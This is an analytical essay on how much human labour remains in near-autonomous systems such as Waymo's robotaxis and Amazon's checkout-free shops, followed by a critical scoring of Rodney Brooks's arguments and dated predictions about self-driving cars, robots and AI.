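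The empty miles add to costs that are already high. Alphabet reports Waymo's results within Other Bets, a group of smaller businesses that lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. At half a million rides a week, the loss would be roughly $300 a ride if all of it were Waymo's. Some of it belongs to other businesses, and much of the rest comes from spending on development and expansion to new cities, so the cost of one more ride is far lower. Investors seem to expect the business to become profitable eventually. Since October 2024, Waymo has raised $21.6 billion from them and borrowed $5 billion more.

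Most of the growth since 2024 has come from using the cars' existing abilities more widely. Once Waymo's system was reliable enough for Phoenix and San Francisco, the company could copy the software into thousands of cars and take it to similar streets elsewhere, with far less work than the first city had needed. This supports Patel's suggestion that a new city need not take another ten years. A forecaster who extended the slow progress of the 2010s in a straight line would have missed the tenfold growth that followed.

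Each new kind of driving brings back at least part of the last-mile problem, as freeways show. They were the first roads Dickmanns's van could handle, in 1987, because an empty motorway has no junctions or pedestrians. As of December 2026, Waymo's driverless cars are not allowed on freeways, where they would encounter cones, closed lanes and police cars.

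## How much human work remains in a system that is almost autonomous?

When a driverless taxi's software cannot make sense of a closed lane or a dead traffic light, the problem usually goes to a person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is awkward. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where a computer ran normal operations and an operator was supposed to take over when something went wrong.

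Designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest. Operators then get worse at these tasks through lack of practice. A skilled operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when the computer fails. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors never would.

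An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks context. In manually run plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operator of an automated system may also not notice the failure at all. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a failure, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm stops working.

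Each further nine of reliability gives operators less practice at stepping in. Someone who intervenes once a year doesn't stay in practice the way someone who intervenes every hour does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training.

### A driver who only watches

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The one employee on board was supposed to watch the road and intervene if necessary. According to the federal investigation, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The employee had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact.

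Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They blamed the employee's phone use and also faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A single crash is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but Google had seen the same inattention when it lent cars to its employees.

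### Help from a distance

Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to shut down. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can usually pull over, and Level 4 services rely on this. Since the car can wait, the person who helps it need not be on board or already paying attention.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can advise a truck, for instance about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer or brake it. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

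Waymo described a similar system in its reply to Markey. Its remote assistants respond to requests from cars rather than monitor particular ones. The software passes each request to a free assistant with the right training, who returns to the pool after an exchange that typically lasts seconds. For the simplest requests, the assistant checks whether the car is clean or still has someone in it. In harder cases, the assistant may suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car can reject the suggestion. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

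Remote driving is a different job, because the person controls the vehicle's movement and any delay in the connection matters. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those in the Philippines. Those delays would be uncomfortable for steering but hardly matter for a question that takes seconds to answer. Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, starting from a standstill. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February had used it only in training.

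One weakness of remote assistance, compared with a driver on board, is that the car has to detect that it needs help. Brooks describes standing in front of a Waymo on his steep San Francisco street to keep it from squeezing past a lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out over the lift gate. The car tried three times before it turned round, and he infers that it had finally called for help. He believes it had not detected the delivery driver at all, and a car does not request help with something it has missed.

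Remote assistants can also give bad advice. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe suggestions. But in one of the school-bus cases now under federal investigation, a Waymo passed a bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant had given it incorrect information. A car can detect an assistant's mistake only if its software has assessed the situation more accurately than the assistant has, but it requests help when that assessment is uncertain.

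### How often do Waymo's cars need help?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called its figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile have fallen significantly over time and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers.

Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote staff are "believed" to give the cars instructions every few miles, but he did not say who believes it. He had earlier assumed that Waymo was like Cruise, which admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time.

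Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough estimate of how many requests its remote assistants can handle. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. The fleet therefore drove about 23,800 miles each hour, or 340 for each assistant on duty. If the cars sent a request every three miles, each assistant would get about 113 an hour, or one every 32 seconds. The assistants could keep up if a typical answer took ten seconds, but if it took a minute, they could answer at most one request every 5.7 miles.

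The staffing figures are compatible with Brooks's estimate, but also with a rate many times lower. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count, since a car could easily send a request every few miles while a person changes what it does only once in hundreds of miles. The figures do limit the total amount of help. If all 70 assistants were always busy, they would spend an average of about 1.8 minutes on each ride. Including the miles driven empty, each ride accounts for about ten miles of driving, which would take a human driver half an hour at 20 miles an hour.

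Chinese companies have used more people per vehicle. Human Progress (2026) reports that regulators there long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, and that Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by 2025. Waymo has about one for every 43. The comparison is loose, because an operator who watches for danger can cover fewer cars than one who only answers requests.

### What happens when every car asks at once?

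Suppose each car needs one minute of help per hour. One person working constantly can then serve 60 cars, so a fleet of 3,000 needs at least 50 people. In practice it needs more, because requests arrive at random and a team with no slack falls steadily behind. With 70 people on duty, standard queueing formulas imply that about one request in 200 would have to wait.

If requests rise tenfold, each car needs a one-minute answer after every six minutes of driving, and the fleet needs 500 people. A staff of 70 can release only 70 cars a minute, so the queue grows until about 420 cars are moving and the other 2,580 are standing still, with an average wait of 36 minutes.

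Pooling works because cars normally get into difficulty at different times. Estimates that make spare parts look so effective rely on the same assumption of independence, which fails when a single cause affects many cars or parts at once.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., as the outage spread, requests began to rise far above their usual volume. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that the spike in requests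 created a backlog, and that some cars held up traffic while they waited. Waymo has not published the number of requests.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that an assistant who treats each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

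The backlog spread to Waymo's other staff. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and that emergency workers once spent 53 minutes on hold. The county's transportation authority says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times (SFCTA, 2026). It also says Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of crews responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

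This was arguably a failure of both software and operational management, though Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it was a failure of management alone. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and kept them as it grew. More staff would have helped, but keeping 500 people on duty in case of a blackout would cost ten times as much as keeping 50.

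Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars don't have to ask for help at each dark traffic signal. It also changed its emergency procedures and gave its hotline staff more training. But at a hearing in March, it declined to tell the city when it would have more capacity to respond.

Removing a human check makes safety depend more on the software. Even if all 7,000 crossings went perfectly, the 3/n rule would show only that the cars fail at fewer than about one dark signal in 2,300, and assistants had confirmed some of those crossings. The change also addresses only one common cause. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, blames Waymo for hours of traffic jams across the north of the city on July 4, when crowds came to see the fireworks. An earthquake could cause a surge of requests and knock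 out the mobile network at the same time.

### Closing doors and moving stuck cars

Some of the remaining work is physical. If a passenger leaves a robotaxi's door open, the car cannot leave until someone closes it. In *When robot taxis get stuck*, Bonos describes a man walking along Sunset Strip in Los Angeles late at night when a synthetic voice from a stopped Waymo asked him to close its right rear door.

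Waymo also pays people to close doors that riders leave open. Fortune (2026) reports that workers on Honk, an app for tow-truck drivers, have received up to $24 for closing a door and up to $80 for towing a car, and that Waymo has begun offering door-closing jobs to DoorDash couriers. The total cost depends on how often doors are left open. If it happened on one ride in 100, paying $24 each time would add 24 cents to the average cost of a ride. Powered doors would eliminate most of the door-closing work without any improvement in the driving software.

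The larger groups of workers are at the depots. Waymo told Markey that remote assistants are a relatively small part of its fleet support staff, which also includes mechanics, cleaners, electricians and security guards. A taxi or Uber driver does or arranges much of this work as part of the job. Comparing a driver's work with remote assistance alone therefore understates the human work a robotaxi needs.

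### Amazon's checkout-free shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what shoppers have taken, and charges them after they leave. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the system relied on more than 1,000 people in India to review video and label it for training. It also reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review, compared with an internal target of 50.

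Amazon disputed this account. It said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system, and checked only a small minority of purchases, where the software could not determine what the shopper had taken. At the time, Amazon was removing Just Walk Out from its large American grocery shops because, it said, customers there wanted to see their spending and savings as they shopped, which its electronic trolleys allow. It kept Just Walk Out in smaller shops and continued to sell it to other businesses.

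The two accounts imply very different amounts of labor per sale. If a review takes two minutes, reviewing 700 sales in 1,000 takes 84 seconds per sale when averaged over all sales, which may be as long as a cashier needs for a small basket. At the target of 50, the average is six seconds. Amazon did have one advantage over Waymo, because its reviewers could finish after the shopper had left. A surge of difficult cases would delay some receipts, whereas at Waymo it could leave cars blocking a street.

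### When does the remaining labour defeat the business case?

Automation saves money only if the machine and the remaining human help together cost less than the labour they replace. The table uses a labour cost of $30 an hour and includes only remote staff or a driver.

| Vehicles per person on duty | Labour cost per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|
| 1 (a safety driver in each car) | $30.00 |
| 3 (the former Chinese requirement) | $10.00 |
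| 20 (Pony.ai in 2025) | $1.50 |
| 43 (Waymo in February 2026) | $0.70 |

A car that needs someone ready to intervene within a second saves no labour, however rarely that person has to act, so a supervised car can gain several nines of reliability without becoming cheaper to run. Most of the saving comes when the car can safely wait for help and one person can look after several cars. Going from one car per person to 20 saves $28.50 an hour, and going from 20 to 43 saves another 80 cents.

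Brooks predicts that the rate of human intervention will determine whether robotaxis are profitable. That no longer looks right for remote assistance at Waymo, where seventy people at $30 an hour cost about 88 cents a ride, compared with about $15 for half an hour of a driver's time. His prediction is more plausible if interventions include tows, cleaning and repairs, which cost more each time and do not become cheaper when an assistant can switch quickly between cars. Waymo has not published what it spends on these.

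The remaining human work is most likely to make automation uneconomic where the original job was quick or poorly paid. Two minutes of help adds little to the cost of a half-hour taxi ride, but it could wipe out the saving on a two-minute checkout. The economics look better when someone else does the work for free. Brooks says that the warehouse robots made by his company, Robust AI, have no remote operators, but anyone nearby can take hold of one and redirect it, so the customer's staff provide the help. In San Francisco, firefighters and police provided some of this help to Waymo by moving its cars. City officials told the company in March that this was not their job, and Waymo agreed that it had relied on them too much.

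## What does Rodney Brooks argue, and how have his predictions fared?

Rodney Brooks entered AI as a graduate student in January 1976 and has built robots for most of the time since. He directed MIT's AI laboratory in the late 1990s and co-founded several robot companies, including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of factory robots, and Robust AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. Brooks says one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows a good deal about how robots perform in everyday use. He also stands to gain from doubts about humanoid robots, which compete with his own for customers and investment.

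Brooks writes bluntly, mostly on his blog. In 2018 The Verge quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggesting that governments should ask people to be "lawful and considerate" around self-driving cars. Brooks replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that if asking worked, governments could end drunk driving the same day. He thinks a product has to cope with people as they are, and he bases many of his objections to AI forecasts on this principle.

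Brooks has not set out his case as a single argument, but it comes to five premises.

1. Exponential growth ends, and AI may never have been growing exponentially.
2. People who watch a machine do one task overestimate what else it can do.
3. AI products succeed mostly where a person smooths over their mistakes, or where a mistake costs little.
4. A robot needs at least ten years beyond a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each further nine.
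5. Research, publicity, mass deployment and economic change run on different clocks, so rapid progress in one does not imply rapid progress in the others.

If all five hold, nobody can tell from a demonstration when a machine will be able to work unattended, and the wait will usually be decades.

### Do exponentials end?

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) uses the iPod to warn against assuming that exponential growth will continue. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes of music in 2003, and the capacity at that price doubled every year, reaching 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone then on sale held 256. Brooks explains that the doubling stopped once an iPod could hold anyone's whole music collection, because customers had no reason to pay for more. He had himself extended the same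 trend for 20 years in MIT Technology Review (2004), where he asked what people might do with 20 million gigabytes in their pockets.

Exponential growth can also stop at a physical limit, as Brooks thinks it has for computer chips. Sometimes growth that looked exponential never was, which is what he suspected of AI. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took thirty years to succeed and then improved results suddenly, but a single jump is not enough to establish a rate of growth.

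Chips could keep shrinking for so long because a circuit only has to detect whether a charge is present. Brooks compares this to a pile of sand, which is still a pile after someone takes away half the grains. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he estimates that engineers halved the current about 22 times, reducing it by a factor of four million. A robot that has to lift real loads might shrink fourfold at best, so he doesn't expect robot labour to become cheap the way computing did.

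This argument is convincing about motors and metal, but much less so about the software that controls them. The claim that every exponential eventually ends is close to a truism, and it doesn't help predict when one will end. When Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, he had four data points and looked only ten years ahead. The doubling slowed but lasted about fifty years. Anyone who dismissed it in 1975 because exponentials end would have been wrong for four decades.

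The iPod comparison also doesn't fit reliability well, because iPod customers had all the memory they wanted, while robotaxi operators still want more reliability. AI progress also looks more regular now than it did in 2017. Waymo's researchers, for instance, have since measured smooth power laws in their driving models.

### Performance and competence

Brooks argued that people overestimated what image-labelling software knew because they judged it as they would judge a person, for whom one correct answer usually implies related knowledge. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume that the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people don't eat them. In 2017 the software could produce the same caption but couldn't answer questions about either fact.

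Brooks visited DeepMind, the Google company whose program AlphaGo had beaten champions at the board game Go. He asked staff there how the program would have done if the organisers had switched from a 19-by-19 board to a 29-by-29 one on the day of a match. They laughed and told him that even an 18-by-18 board would have defeated it.

Robot demonstrations can mislead even more. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, Brooks describes sharing a stage with humanoid robots that appeared to walk and chat by themselves. A team of about six people controlled each robot from out of sight, and stagehands had placed the props to the millimetre.

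Brooks made this premise his first law in 2024, in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. The law is a generalization about human psychology, and he supports it with anecdotes rather than measurements of how far people overestimate a system's competence. A current chatbot can caption the Frisbee photograph and answer all his questions about it, so the gap between performance and competence has narrowed for general-purpose models, but it remains wide for a robot that has practised one dance on one floor.

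People can also make the opposite mistake of taking one failure as proof of general incompetence. Brooks recalls that when he first used ChatGPT for programming, it invented functions that did not exist in Apple's software and apologized when he asked for their documentation. By January 2026 he accepted that specialized coding assistants no longer caused such problems.

### The person who smooths over mistakes

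Brooks says that AI has had "a pass" on reliability because people fill in what it misses, much as they do for small children. A search engine offers several results and the user picks one, so it can be useful with a much higher error rate than a program that had to act on its first answer. A Roomba has a handle so that its owner can pick it up when it gets into trouble. Robots lose this advantage when they have to deal with a physical world that does not compensate for their mistakes.

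The robots that iRobot sent to the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 show how people and robots can work together. The robots entered buildings too radioactive for people and sent back pictures of pressure dials. Operators watched through the cameras, chose the routes and gave detailed instructions for each unusual door handle. The robots' software built maps, planned paths and retraced the route when the radio link failed.

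Companies can also deploy software faster when its mistakes do little harm. Brooks noted in 2017 that Facebook released new features almost hourly because it could withdraw a faulty one with little harm. Facebook took more care with the software that placed advertisements, where a fault would lose money.

The products themselves provide good evidence for this premise, but Brooks's figures for how much help they need are less dependable. In 2024 he wrote that San Francisco's driverless cars received remote help every couple of minutes. By January 2026 his figure was every few miles, which is several times less often at city speeds. He gave no source for either figure. He also wrote that every customer in Amazon's checkout-free shops took up an hour or more of remote workers' time. For his claim to hold even at the reported rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, which Amazon disputed, each review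 would have had to take nearly an hour and a half.

### Ten years for each nine

The third law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* is the premise closest to the last-mile problem. Under this law, a robot technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement after a lab demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Brooks adds, "Every 10 more years gets another 9 in reliability." At that rate, a robot first demonstrated in 2026 would reach 99.9% in about 2036 and 99.9999% in about 2066.

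Brooks's reason is that a laboratory has many graduate students eager to help the robot through its demonstration, while a customer has nobody. Engineers then need years to learn where a method fails, and more years to make the product handle those failures. He has "rarely" seen a method less than ten years old in a working robot. This is a rule of thumb from nearly five decades of practice, and he cites no dataset. He states the success rate per attempt at a task but doesn't define how large a task is.

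Waymo's record allows a rough check of Brooks's rule of one nine per decade. Google's cars completed their ten 100-mile routes by about 2010. Ten years later, Waymo's test drivers in California were reporting a takeover about once every 30,000 miles. At that rate, 99.97% of ten-mile trips would need no takeover, so the decade as a whole fits the rule quite well. But progress in the second half of the decade was much faster than the rule implies. Takeovers had been 25 times as frequent in 2015, and an improvement that large would have taken 14 years at one nine per decade. Takeovers are an imperfect measure of failure, but the discrepancy is large.

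The rule's predictions also depend heavily on which demonstration counts as the starting point. If it is Dickmanns's van in 1987, driverless cars should have been 99.9% reliable around the turn of the century. Brooks can reply that he wrote "10+ years" and that he meant a demonstration of the actual task. Both replies are fair, but they make the rule hard to refute, because only a robot that became reliable sooner than the rule predicts could count against it.

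### Four clocks

In August 2026, Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* added the last premise of his argument, that people make bad forecasts by jumping between processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far more | Neural networks: first model in 1943, breakthrough in 2012 |
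| Generating publicity | Months | Advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year |
| Deploying a finished product at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix: begun in 1969; Microsoft adopted its descendant Linux in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years | Household electricity, container shipping |

In 2017, Brooks gave better evidence that new technology spreads slowly. He described factories that still ran on programmable logic controllers, which manufacturers introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays. Engineers still program them as if they were networks of relays, and changing how information flows through a factory can take consultants and electricians weeks. One large manufacturer told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. The US military was similarly slow to adopt GPS. It began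 launching the satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and did not generally accept that it was useful until the early 2000s.

These cases show that useful technology can spread slowly, but Brooks chose them to illustrate that point, so they can't be used to estimate a typical speed. A fair estimate would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to how fast they spread. The distinction between the processes still helps explain how AI companies can announce new abilities every few weeks while many workplaces barely change.

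### Scoring the 2018 predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are "no earlier than" predictions, which fail only if the event happens before the given year. Others are "by" predictions, which fail if the event hasn't happened by the given year. A few include both kinds of date.

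A forecaster can make a no-earlier-than prediction safer by choosing a distant year, so a good record with such predictions means little unless other people expected the event sooner. Here, car and technology executives had been promising self-driving cars within a few years. The table's entries on robots follow the January 2026 scorecard and mid-2026 update by Brooks, who judges other people's demonstrations strictly.

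| Event | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted driverless taxis in one major US city | 2021 or 2022 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in 2020, Cruise in San Francisco in 2022 | Held, unless suburbs count |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo grew from five cities to 15 during 2026 | Held |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Far short of 50 | Open, likely to hold |
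| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up in one major city | 2032 | Waymo looked like this by January 2025 | Failed, unless remote help disqualifies it |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Almost certain to hold |
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023 | Language models took over public discussion in 2023 | Held, narrowly |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Little progress except in suction grippers | Open |
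| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any home | 2026 | None | Held |
| The same home robot on sale | 2030 (expensive), 2035 (affordable) | None | Open |
| A robot that carries parcels from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 (demonstration), 2028 (in use) | None | Held for the demonstration, likely to hold for use |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | None | Open, likely to hold |

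Brooks's original post gives 2022 for his earliest taxi prediction, while his later scorecards give 2021, although he says he has not changed the dates. Cruise's service in June 2022 is consistent with either date. Waymo's suburban service in October 2020 came before both, so the prediction holds only if the suburbs of Phoenix don't count as part of a major city.

The ten-city prediction is his best. He named 2025 when the industry expected much faster progress, and the event came in 2026. His wording also required the cars to work with human drivers at other times, which no service does, but that condition only makes the prediction safer. The electric-car prediction has held, but it isn't informative. He chose 2027 and was attacked for pessimism, yet electric cars have not come close to 30% of sales, and he now says he was an extreme optimist.

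Brooks's prediction of a "next big thing" beyond deep learning came true only on a generous reading, because language models are deep neural networks. He points out that the idea already existed, as he had predicted, since researchers had published the key paper behind language models in June 2017. But he also admits that he did not know what the new thing would be, and that in early 2023 he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic logic.

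The results of some of Brooks's predictions about robots depend on what he accepts. He does not count small four-legged robots as home robots, even if they can climb steps, because they are unsafe near children and can do little else in a house. He dismisses many humanoid demonstrations because they take place in staged settings, with wide, clear walkways and no people around. These standards are sensible for a useful product, but other judges might already have accepted a demonstration.

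The predictions with deadlines have done worse. Few of them are about AI and robotics, so the table also includes those about spaceflight. It leaves out three about when the press would turn against deep learning because they are too vague to score.

| Event | By | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2027 | Language models, 2023 | Met, if they count |
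| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2040 | Not yet | Open |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2031 | No city has seriously considered it | Open, unlikely |
| A US rocket next takes people into orbit | 2021 | SpaceX did so in 2020 | Met |
| Two US companies have done so | 2022 | Boeing was second, in June 2024 | Missed |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2026 | Seven flights in 2025, then a two-year pause | Missed |

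Brooks expected too much in both misses, so he has been right mainly when he predicted that something would not happen soon. His predictions of when something would happen were too optimistic about as often as they were right, although the sample is tiny. Brooks himself similarly concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well" but that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

### Does a taxi with remote staff count as driverless?

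The free-pick-up prediction is the one clear challenge to his record. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", seven years before his earliest date (eight by his count). He did not accept that the prediction had failed, because remote staff sometimes help the cars, and in 2018 everyone had been promising cars that needed no such help.

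Brooks had reason to distrust the word "driverless". In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he described news reports that driverless taxis had reached Tokyo. The service was one taxi making four round trips a day on the same route, with a person in the driver's seat.

Waymo is a very different case. Brooks says that Level 4 does not allow remote helpers, but SAE International's standard does. His 2018 prediction did not exclude them either; it required free choice of pick-up and drop-off points and explicitly allowed a restricted area. Waymo's cars also get little remote help, at an estimated cost of less than a dollar a ride.

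Brooks also changed his position in mid-2026, when he decided that services with remote staff would count towards the fifty-city prediction, which he was confident of winning anyway. If the same rule applies to his prediction about free pick-up, that prediction failed. It would be unfair to relax the rule only for a prediction he already expected to win.

Brooks has two better defences. One is that Waymo still chooses some of the stopping places. In August 2026 Brooks complained that a Waymo had left him somewhere other than his house after he spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. The other is that Waymo hasn't been shown to make a profit. In 2018 Brooks wrote that his milestones concerned "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and that the real test would come when the owners were making money. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profit or loss, but the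 group of businesses that includes it still loses about $2 billion a quarter. This defence is stronger than the one about remote staff because Brooks set the condition in advance.

Driverless taxi services have not developed the way Brooks expected. He expected taxis with fixed stops to reach fifty cities no earlier than 2028, and flexible pick-up to reach its first city only after that. He also thought cities would have to set aside lanes and whole districts for driverless cars. Waymo offered flexible pick-up from the start in its first big cities. Its software adapted to ordinary streets full of human drivers, and the cities made few changes.

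His shorter-term forecast for Waymo was also too low. In January 2026 he expected it to grow from five cities to ten during the year, mainly because Waymo had promised five more and had kept its earlier promises. He repeated the figure mid-year. Waymo was in 15 cities by the end of October, having added twice as many as he expected.

The fifty-city prediction should still hold. To reach fifty, Waymo would need to add 35 cities by the end of 2027, almost three a month, and it added about one a month in 2026. A literal count would raise its total slightly, because Waymo counts Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale as part of Phoenix, though all three are among the hundred biggest American cities. Tesla may add others. Brooks declared the prediction correct 18 months early. He will probably be right, but a forecast should not be scored as correct before its deadline.

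### Can language models reason?

Brooks wrote in 2024 that language models "cannot reason at all". He added that people who describe what the models do as a different kind of reasoning will make gross errors in predicting how well the technology works. A year later he repeated that the models can only predict likely next words, and that many researchers and investors were betting on an ability to reason that the models did not have.

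His statement makes one claim about what happens inside the models and another about what to expect from them, and the second has failed. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, working with the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked every step, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone who took Brooks at his word in 2024 would have ruled out such a proof. His prediction was badly wrong because he denied that the models could reason.

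Brooks could still be right that the models do not think as people do. But people can use a valid proof without settling that question, and a claim that is consistent with every possible result doesn't help with forecasting.

In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He inferred that AI was a long way from writing better AI than people could. He was right about the software of 2017, but less than a decade later his inference looks poor.

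Two of his other ideas hold up better. He had advised developers to surround AI systems with mechanisms that keep them within bounds, and a proof checker is a very strict mechanism of this kind because it rejects any invalid step. His warning about competence also still applies, because a model that can prove a famous theorem may be useless for loading a dishwasher.

Brooks has been more careful about jobs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him saying that we are "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job, replacing the world's drivers or replacing scientists with AI programs. Nearly two years later, all three occupations still exist, but "on the verge" gives no date, and a job can change a great deal without disappearing.

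### What does Brooks expect by 2036?

In March 2025, Brooks published five predictions for the period up to January 1, 2036. Two have little to do with the last mile. In these, he expects successful quantum computers to simulate physical systems directly, and several promising alternatives to today's neural networks to emerge with no clear winner.

Brooks predicts that Waymo and Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. "No one else matters," he wrote. Tesla's growth in Texas during 2026 has already put that in doubt. If Tesla fails, he will have been right about it, but his prediction rules out success by any third company.

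Brooks expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. The companies building humanoid robots mostly train them on video and recorded movements, while human dexterity depends heavily on touch, which involves at least 18 families of neurons. Brooks says nobody is collecting rich data on touch. He also expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe near people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. An ordinary industrial robot has a red button that cuts the power to its motors, but a balancing robot may fall on somebody when its power goes off.

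Some manufacturers share his doubts. Brooks cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which makers of humanoids said their machines were not yet much use for industrial or domestic work. But his prediction that robот dexterity will still be "pathetic" in 2036 is hard to test because the word is vague. He allows that dexterity may improve markedly by then and still be pathetic, so he could claim success even if robots were stacking shelves and folding laundry. A stated success rate on a list of household tasks would have made a fairer test.

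His last prediction is that the language models people find tolerable will be those that can explain which data led to which outputs, and that developers will compete over the mechanisms that keep models within bounds. The part about mechanisms already looks sound, but the part about explanation does not so far. Brooks cites the links that Google's Gemini gives with its answers as an early sign of such explanation. These links can help readers check an answer, but they don't identify the training data that produced it.

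### Does software spread faster than hardware?

Most of Brooks's experience is with machines that have to be built, shipped and repaired. The most serious objection to his argument is that AI software can spread without these steps. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people were using it within three years.

Brooks argues that although another copy of a program costs nothing to make, software still takes 20 years or more to spread fully, because some businesses wait to see how others get on and some do not want to change how they work. His best example is IPv6, a system of internet addresses that engineers defined in 1996 because the old system was running out of them. IPv6 faced no technical obstacles, yet Brooks reports that the old system still carried 99% of traffic in 2014, and that by the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2% and 20%, depending on the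 type of traffic. By his own methods, he would have expected everyone to be using IPv6 by about 2010.

IPv6, however, was unusually hard to get people to adopt because it brought little benefit to early users. Everyone they wanted to reach still used IPv4, and engineers kept finding ways to make IPv4 last longer. A programmer who starts using an AI assistant benefits the same day, even if nobody else uses one. Brooks's argument is stronger for whole organizations, because millions of employees can use chatbots for years before their employers reorganize work around the technology.

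Under the August 2026 post, a reader objected that these cycles are getting shorter, so what took the car 50 years might take generative AI ten. Brooks answered that people in every earlier boom had also believed their time was different, and he compared the reader to someone expecting to be alive for the return of Jesus. That history is a good reason for suspicion, but data could show whether technologies now spread faster, and he offered none. Another reader, replying to Brooks in 2025, wrote that companies were already laying people off because of AI agents and seemed pleased with the results. This is only an anecdote, but if such layoffs are common, companies are reorganizing sooner than Brooks expects.

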